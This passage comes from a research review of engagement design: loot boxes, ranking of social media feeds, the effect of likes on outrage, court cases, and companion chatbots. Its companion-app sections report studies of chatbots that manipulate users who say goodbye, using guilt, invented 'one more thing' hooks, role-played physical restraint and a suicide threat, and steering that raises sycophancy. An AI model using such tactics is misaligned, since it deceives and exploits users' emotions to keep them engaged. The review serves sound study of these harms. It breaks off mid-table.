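Belgium tried to ban paid loot boxes. Its gambling regulator decided that they were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a licence. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the country and found that 82% still made money from random prizes, as did 80.2% of those rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Some well-known companies had removed their loot boxes, but this left room for less scrupulous competitors. Players could also easily get around the technical blocks, and Xiao expects some of the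 most dedicated players, who probably spend the most, to do so.

In December 2024, the Belgian regulator acknowledged that the ban had been difficult to enforce and concluded that banning paid random items was not desirable, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. The following month, a court in Antwerp held in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. The case then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union on points of law, but the parties settled before that court ruled.

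In China, sellers of physical mystery boxes must publish the odds and may not sell the boxes to young children. Petrova describes a Canadian survey whose researchers suggest age checks and compulsory spending limits for loot boxes, as in casinos.

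## Feeds optimised for engagement

Unlike slot machines and loot boxes, most social media platforms are free to use. They depend on advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer and see more of it, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains. To keep people there, platforms use engagement optimisation, which means choosing which posts to show by predicting what each user will click on, reply to or keep watching.

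### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app, the platform gathers posts she could see. A machine-learning model uses records of past behaviour to predict how likely she is to react to each post in various ways. The platform combines these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

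Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a feed ranked posts using only these two predictions, with a weight of 27 for replies and 1 for likes. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.47. She has a 2% chance of liking an insulting post about her political party and a 5% chance of replying to it, so that post scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.37 and appears above the photo.

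The calculation doesn't include her reason for replying. Whether she is furious, amused or keen to correct a mistake, the platform would record the same reply. The model can predict that reply just from the fact that people like her tend to reply to posts like this one. A feed can therefore come to provoke people even though the system contains no description of anger.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

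Companies often treat engagement as evidence of what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this can go wrong even for a company that only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest who ate them was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

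In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The post on the screen appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. If it does, the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough. After each post, there is a probability q that it is still interested. Each post also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. The impulsive self then continues for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, which give the reflective self nothing and still cost W each. This gives two formulas:

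Average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average value is negative, the reflective self keeps the user away from the platform altogether. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the company gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average posts per visit | Average value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
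| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

The company can measure only the number of posts in a visit, so each change looks like an improvement until p reaches 0.95. At that point a visit would last 29 posts and have a value of −9, so the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

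Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the company made its posts interesting enough to raise q to 0.95, with no moreishness, the average visit would last 20 posts and be worth 20 to the user. In the company's data, these visits would look almost the same as the 19-post visits worth only 1. Moreish content can be good for users too. A gripping documentary, for example, may appeal to both selves.

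The model doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how worthwhile the visit will be. If so, a company could learn more about value from whether people come back than from how long they stay. But the assumption doesn't fit a user who opens the app out of habit whenever she sits down on the bus. Treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones is also disputable, since someone who means to read only serious news may be too strict with herself about cat videos.

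### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether people use social media more than they want to. In a randomised experiment, they temporarily paid some people to cut down. These people still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. When people could set limits on their own future screen time, their use fell substantially. People who already used their phones only as much as they wanted would have had little reason to set such limits.

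Allcott and colleagues applied an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on social media. Under this estimate, someone with average self-control problems who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend about 69 minutes without those problems. The estimate doesn't measure how many users are addicted.

This is fairly strong evidence of influence through motivation, because people acted on their wish to use social media less as soon as they had a tool to do so. But the figure depends on the economic model, and it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking, since messages from friends could be hard to resist however the feed is ranked. People were also partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how today's use would affect tomorrow's. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy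 brief for the Brookings Institution, the three economists recommend that governments consider measures to help users follow their own long-run preferences.

### What people say they want to see

To study ranking itself, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten the platform's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

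The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Readers said they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06), but they preferred the political tweets from the chronological feed (by 0.18).

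Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Together, these results suggest that a feed can keep people on a platform longer partly by showing them posts they would rather not see. But Twitter measured time on the whole platform, so the non-political posts may explain the extra time.

Ranking by what people say they want would also have problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's ratings, the ten highest-rated tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other side had disappeared. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a much larger supply might find more civil posts from the other side.

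Epstein and colleagues compared what 715 American X users valued, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm promoted values that were negatively correlated with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

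Replies may explain part of the mismatch. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but this was much less true of the posts they replied to. If users reply to argue and the platform weights replies heavily, it will show them more posts to argue with. The study did not test this explanation experimentally, and its data on individual behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

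### How likes affect posting

Users also reward each other's posts with likes. This is closer to reinforcement in the strict sense, because researchers can count how often someone posts after receiving more or fewer likes.

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) modelled posting on social media as similar to an animal's pressing a lever for food. An animal that can press whenever it likes will press faster when food arrives at a higher rate, because it misses more food by waiting. Their model balances the reward a user misses by waiting against the effort of making a post, and uses reward prediction errors to adjust how long the user waits before posting again.

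Researchers fitted a model of reward learning to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70% of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. The average gap between Instagram posts was 18% shorter when the estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low, a difference of about eight hours. On the forums, the gap was between 8% and 18% shorter.

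Such data can't rule out other explanations. Someone on holiday may take better pictures, get more likes and post more often because she has more to show. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes during a 25-minute session. For half the session, each post received 0 to 9 likes, and for the other half, 10 to 19. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

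Learning from likes is probably only part of the explanation. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users. The model that best fitted the data, ahead of the one by Lindström and colleagues, combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at the same pace. People who posted more often relied more on the tendency to keep the same pace, which Turner and colleagues interpret as habit. This is weaker evidence of habit than a devaluation test would give, because someone who posts every day for work would show the same pattern. The study found no significant relationship between either process and users' wellbeing.

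These two studies are about when people post, but whether likes also change what people say matters more for the question of influence. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them.

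When people received more likes and shares for outraged tweets, they expressed more outrage the next day. The effect was small. A user who usually got five likes and shares, but got ten for expressing outrage, would be expected to express 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Feedback that was better than in the previous week predicted more outrage, as expected if people learn from reward prediction errors, but worse feedback predicted less outrage in only one of the two groups of users.

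A scandal that lasts several days could increase both outrage and the likes it receives. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants repeatedly chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post on a simulated Twitter. Over the course of the experiment, they learned to choose whichever kind earned more likes.

The experiments show that likes can teach people which kind of post to choose. But participants had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible, so the results don't show that people would change what they say without one. A like is also information about what others approve of, much like an interviewer's "good". Participants who had first scrolled through a feed full of outrage were more likely to choose an outraged tweet from the start, and likes changed their choices less afterwards. On Twitter itself,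 too, feedback had less effect on people in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common.

Brady and colleagues measured only what people wrote, so users may have expressed more outrage without feeling more of it. Even so, the added outrage changes the content of public debate, and ranking could contribute to that change. If outraged posts attract engagement, the ranking system will show them to more people, and their authors will be rewarded with more likes.

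### Experiments that changed the feed

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and his colleagues built feeds for 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky and followed them for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. An engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

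This null result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about likes, because the experiment changed what participants saw but presumably had little effect on who saw their posts or how many likes they received. The result does count against the idea that seeing more outrage soon makes people express it. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that engagement-based feeds led people to overestimate how normal such posts were, and that this overestimate was associated with intending to write more of them. In the Bluesky experiment, however, eight weeks of exposure produced no detectable change in people's behaviour.

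Evidence on political attitudes is mixed. Researchers working with Meta tested chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts and feeds with less content from like-minded sources on its platforms. None of these changes affected polarisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later seven-week experiment, conducted in 2023. People who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions, for example on the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This may be because a ranked feed influences which accounts people follow, and they keep seeing those accounts in a chronological feed.

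Other researchers have altered feeds without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a tool that uses language models to detect posts on X that express hostility between parties or antidemocratic attitudes, and moves them up or down users' feeds. After people saw fewer such posts near the top of their feeds for ten days, their feelings towards the other party had improved by about two points on a 100-point scale.

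*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 participants used a browser extension that either kept the normal ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or applied one of five alternatives, such as promoting posts that people in both parties would value, or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades.

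The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents or support for political violence. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. It also couldn't change what other people wrote, whereas changing the ranking for everyone might.

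Small or null effects on political attitudes are weak evidence about influence through motivation, because a feed could keep someone scrolling for an extra hour every night without changing how she feels about either party. The results on time spent are more relevant. They suggest that platforms could remove some of the most provocative content without losing much engagement, but they don't show what would happen if a platform stopped optimising for engagement altogether.

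### Court rulings in the United States

American courts have begun to treat the design of social media platforms as a possible cause of harm. A California jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by making their services addictive. In June 2026, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the verdict at $6 million.

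A judge in New Mexico then found that Meta had created a public nuisance. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to introduce safety measures for young users. According to a blog post by rawveg, *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, the order left the feed unchanged.

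On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court allowed more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat to continue (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*). The companies had relied on Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The court rejected that defence at this stage, but did not decide whether the companies' designs had harmed anyone. Claims by 29 state attorneys general can also go ahead (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta, TikTok Must Face States' 'Addiction' Claims, Appeals Court Says*).

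Another dispute is whether governments may regulate feeds directly. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors, and its opponents argued that such feeds are protected speech. In August 2026, a judge refused to block the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the judge called these feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech. The research on X and Twitter complicates that description, because what people engage with can differ from what they say they want to see.

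## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Social media users usually leave by just closing the app. Users of companion apps, which sell a chatbot as a friend, partner or character, often say goodbye first, and the chatbot's reply is a last chance to keep them there. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) puts the share of users who say goodbye at about 11% to 20%, depending on the data set, and at more than half on some apps after longer conversations.

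Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They collected real apps' replies to 1,200 goodbyes, then tested some of those replies on people in experiments.

### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers tested six apps and collected 200 replies from each. Every test began with a new account or a fresh conversation, ran for four pairs of messages and ended with a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then classified the apps' replies to the goodbyes and agreed on nearly all of them.

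| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, or 374 replies out of 1,000. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), which summarizes the newest version, gives the figure as "over one-third", and Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) gives it as "nearly 40%". The 2025 working paper also gives "nearly half" in one place, but its own counts don't support that. Most people leave without saying goodbye, so only about 4% to 7% of visits would end with such a reply if these rates held generally.

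The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because some replies combined several.

- Premature exit suggests that the user is leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" (34%)
- Emotional neglect implies that leaving hurts the chatbot: "I exist solely for you, remember?" (21%)
- Emotional pressure to respond demands an answer: "Why? Are you going somewhere?" (20%)
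- Fear of missing out offers something to stay for, such as a selfie the chatbot claims to have taken (16%)
- Coercive restraint describes stopping the user, for instance by grabbing their arm (13%)
- Ignoring the goodbye means carrying on as if the user hadn't sent it (3%)

The most common tactic, a reply such as "leaving already?", is also one of the mildest. Friends often say this to each other, and few people would call it manipulation. The audit also can't show that anyone designed these replies to keep users. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye because that is his role. Flourish, which is meant to support mental health, shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way, but one exception is little evidence of why the others do.

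### An experiment with 1,161 people

In May 2025, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to send one of three goodbyes. The researchers had randomly assigned them to six groups. One group received a friendly farewell wishing them a calm and peaceful day, and each of the others received a reply that used one of the tactics. A button to end the conversation then appeared, and participants could press it immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The experiment did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette credits all six tactics with an effect.

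| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further words | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

All five tactics increased all three measures. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent almost 16 times as many messages as the control group and stayed 82 seconds longer. The researchers describe the rise in messages as a 14-fold increase, apparently because they count only the messages added.

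Those 82 seconds would be more worrying if the participants had been trying to leave. They said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have been happy to keep talking. But they also had no relationship with Jessie, so the experiment could underestimate the effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

A bigger problem is that the control reply, a friendly farewell, closes the conversation, while all the other replies invite an answer. Many people would probably have answered an ordinary question too, such as whether they had enjoyed the chat. Without a group that was asked one, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from giving people something to reply to.

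Participants' messages support this concern. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had sent at least one more message, 50 for each tactic. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Replies were polite in 42.8%, showed curiosity in 30.5% and were hostile in 14.8%, and some fell into more than one category. When Jessie role-played grabbing one participant's arm, the participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Much of the extra engagement therefore consisted of people trying to leave politely, which a company that counts messages would record as interest.

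### Shorter conversations and costs to the company

In another experiment, 1,160 people talked to the companion for either five or 15 minutes and then received either a neutral farewell or the hint of one more thing. The hint again kept people talking, and it worked equally well after both lengths. So the hint doesn't need much of a relationship to work, though this experiment can't show whether months of intimacy would change its effect.

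The tactics could drive users away in the longer run. To test this, the researchers showed 1,137 people a short written exchange from a fictional app and asked how they would react. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after coercive restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. These three tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app. Premature exit and fear of missing out had no significant effect on either measure.

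These ratings are reactions to an imagined app, and people often keep using products they say they would abandon. If the ratings are roughly right, though, the tactic that held people longest did the company almost no harm. A company that tested different replies and kept whichever produced the most messages would soon adopt that tactic.

The audit gives little sign that companies had already done this. Fear of missing out accounted for only 16% of the manipulative replies. Premature exit was more than twice as common, yet it was one of the two weakest tactics. This pattern fits chatbots that imitate clingy people better than apps fine-tuned to prolong goodbyes. But the researchers could not see how the companies trained or instructed their chatbots, and the apps may have changed since.

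### Curiosity, obligation and belief

To find out why people stayed, De Freitas and his colleagues asked them how curious, angry and guilty they had felt just after the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy talking longer. They tested statistically whether these feelings accounted for the extra engagement.

Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, perhaps because people complained and then left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. People who stayed for several minutes might also have concluded afterwards that they must have been curious.

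The experiment on conversation length supports the role of curiosity. After 15 minutes of chat, the hint raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100, while expected enjoyment was 57 with the hint and 58 without it. This looks like an increase in wanting without one in liking, but participants rated only how much fun they expected continuing to be. Curious people also tended to expect more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.74), so the two are hard to separate in individuals.

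The hint also works through belief. "I want to say one more thing" makes users curious only if they believe the chatbot has something to add. But a language model generates its next message only after the user replies, so the one more thing usually doesn't exist yet. The people who stayed to hear it wrote about five words per message, half as many as those who received the other tactics, and typically answered with something like "Sure what is it?"

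If belief matters, people should be less curious when they suspect a trick. According to Harvard VPAL, the newest version of the research finds that curiosity does less to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. The researchers call this a cognitive defence. It resembles people's vigilance towards dubious claims, although a hook may also be less appealing once someone has recognised it.

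It is less clear how often people recognise the tactic. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation through fear of missing out. Yet the people who read the written exchanges rated it as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but didn't hold it against the company. Perhaps people spot it more easily in someone else's conversation than in their own.

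Premature exit and pressure to respond seem to depend more on obligation. Of the people who answered "You're leaving already?", 55% did so politely and only 11% showed curiosity. Obligation could still play a part even though the study found no effect of guilt, because the guilt questions asked about remorse and wanting to apologise, and a person can answer out of good manners without feeling either. The statistical test did not include politeness. People can also feel this obligation without any false belief about the chatbot. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this doesn't change how they respond.

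Emotional neglect is different, because a plea not to be abandoned has more force if the user thinks the chatbot is something that can be abandoned. Few people seem to have thought this about Jessie after 15 minutes with it. About a fifth of those who answered the plea were hostile, and one told Jessie that it was about to stop existing.

Long-term users can feel very differently. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, nearly all of them aged 18 to 25, and collected chat extracts from most of them. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore she did. She had come to think that a companion might feel alive only while his user was talking to him, so she felt it would be unkind to ignore him.

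Another woman decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". A third tried to break up with a possessive character, and the chatbot replied with a suicide threat, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a real person.

Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and by contacting some who had posted about their relationships, so their interviews can't establish how common such pleas are. They also didn't measure how the messages affected anyone's use. Still, the interviews show why the absence of guilt in a 15-minute experiment is a poor guide to a relationship that has lasted for months.

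A third of the people who answered coercive restraint were hostile, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" They stayed to object, and their objections counted as engagement. The tactic probably doesn't work through curiosity or a belief that the chatbot can stop anyone from leaving. Ignoring the goodbye remains untested, but it might keep polite people longest, since they would have to either repeat themselves or leave mid-conversation.

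Like the petition study, these experiments can't show reinforcement, because each person said goodbye only once. If the app hints that it has one more thing to say and the user finds it worth hearing, that could reward her for staying and make her more likely to stay next time. If it is always dull, she might learn to ignore the hint. Users who dislike pleading might also learn to leave without saying goodbye.

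### Levels, streaks and unprompted messages

Companion apps also offer rewards much closer to those in the reinforcement experiments. Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* explains that users earn experience points by chatting, with no daily limit, and that points raise their level and unlock rewards. It adds that "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!" This gives users a reason to talk more if they enjoy their companion's good mood or feel responsible for it.

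Karpas compares companion apps to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

Replika users get coins when they reach a new level, and paying subscribers also get gems, which anyone can buy with money. Users can spend both on clothes and furniture for the companion or on changing its appearance or personality. Replika says it also rewards users for opening the app each day, with a "special surprise" on the seventh consecutive day, after which the count starts again. As with the vouchers for cocaine users, the longer people keep a streak going, the more they lose by breaking it, although a Replika user can lose at most a week's progress towards a virtual gift.

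Most of these rewards are predictable. A user knows that chatting will bring points and that the seventh day will bring a surprise, so neither is on a variable-ratio schedule, although the user doesn't know what the surprise will contain. Replika has also introduced quests, in which users complete tasks such as dressing up or exchanging photos and collect coins, gems and gifts "hidden in mysterious spheres".

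Talkie seems to go further towards the loot box. In a review, a user who posts as Indrid Cold describes a feature called gacha, a term for random draws that comes from Japanese capsule-toy machines. It gives users collectable cards, some of which the chatbots send during conversations. The user was "particularly fond of" the feature but complained that it had stopped working properly. A random prize from a character the user likes could combine two kinds of reward, but a single review can't show whether it makes people talk for longer.

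Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has companion characters with relationship levels. When the characters launched, Social Media Today reported that users had to reach a certain level before a character would interact sexually. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a product test by an American organisation that rates technology for families, found that users raised the level by talking to a companion and doing things it "likes", and unlocked clothing for it by keeping up a streak. Users are rewarded for more conversation with more intimacy, which makes it hard to tell the game from the relationship.

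These features reward people who are already using the app, but unprompted messages can also bring back people who aren't. According to Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications*, users who switch on notifications can expect messages throughout the day, which may follow up on an earlier conversation or ask how they are feeling. Replika's app store listing promises that the companion checks in "when it matters, not just when you open the app". Grok's companions sent Common Sense Media's testers invitations to continue conversations, including sexual ones.

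Such a message can be useful, like a reminder about an exam. It can also be a cue that makes someone want to chat, or put pressure on people who dislike leaving messages unanswered. While one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend in another city, her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and adding, "I could be better." She disliked them, which suggests that such messages can drive people away as well as draw them in.

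Common Sense Media concludes that levels and streaks create dependency. But its testers used accounts they had set up themselves, so they could document the features but not their effects on ordinary users. Replika's descriptions contain no measurements of these effects either. There is also little evidence for broader claims about dependence on chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

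The companies could easily measure the effects of these features. A company could switch off streaks for a random half of its app's new users and leave the chatbot unchanged, then compare how often each half came back and how satisfied they were with the time they spent. If streaks brought people back more often without making them any more satisfied, that would be good evidence of influence through motivation.

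## A month of conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues ran a trial much like this in spring 2025, but varied the chatbot's personality instead of its streaks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Every weekday for a month, people in Britain talked to a chatbot that behaved either like a new friend or like a formal piece of software. The researchers wanted to know whether people would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction.

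### How a steering vector sets warmth

A relationship-seeking chatbot displays personality and feelings, discloses things about itself, and acts invested in the user. A written instruction to be friendly will produce this behaviour, but users can easily override the instruction. When simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to change its manner, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

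The trials used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector, v, is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations, h, at one layer while the model is running:

h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector v steers the model. At +1 the researchers add one full copy of v, at −1 they subtract one, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. To find v, they used nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm adjusted v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the relationship-avoiding ones less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. The simulated users could hardly change the steered model's behavior, even at a λ of 1.5.

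This method requires access to the model's activations, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download. In a test with 297 people, the model's replies seemed steadily warmer and more sociable as λ increased, and remained coherent. With λ between −1 and +1, its scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming stayed within 2% to 5% of normal.

The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. People who received a warmer chatbot probably also received one that agreed with them more, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

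### Four weeks of ratings

The main trial began with 2,028 adults representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly gave each person a chatbot with a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Half the participants discussed personal subjects such as health, work and relationships, and the other half debated government policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations.

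Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes at a time and rated it after each conversation. Every Friday, they answered questions about their attachment to it. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the end. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with the chatbot and completed another survey a month later.

The main comparison was between warm models (λ above 0) and cold ones (λ below 0). All measures in this table ran from 0 to 100.

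| Measure | Warm models' lead over cold models (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

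The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank by 62%, although their own ratings fell by only 0.17 points per conversation, or about three points over the month. Slightly more than half of the change came from the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation. A company that compared the two after a single conversation would still have greatly overestimated the warm models' lead after a month.

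Sadness at the end of each week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer models. People's sense of being understood fell over the same period, also slightly faster with warmer models. The researchers contrast this with a healthy friendship, in which the excitement fades but understanding deepens.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks, "finished" meant a weekend's break, but in the last it meant the end of the chatbot and of a job that paid £12 an hour. Because participants were randomly assigned, this change in meaning can't explain the difference between warm and cold models, but it could explain much of the rise that all the groups shared.

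Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (a λ of about 0.5), and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and her colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. This pattern differs from most addictions, where a larger dose usually strengthens dependence.

### No benefit to health

The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, then combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects. Warm models improved people's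 mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold models did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Reliance depended more on what people discussed than on how warm the chatbot was. People who discussed their personal lives relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from week to week. They also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

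The personal conversations weren't necessarily harmful. Compared with people who had one session, those who discussed their lives for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. The researchers therefore suggest that personal conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them. But they did not randomly assign people to the month-long or the single-session trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

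### Wanting more while liking less

The averages can't show whether wanting and liking diverged within the same person, so the researchers estimated two trends for each participant, in how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot and in how sad they were at the end of each week. They then used the two trends to divide participants into four groups.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
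| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
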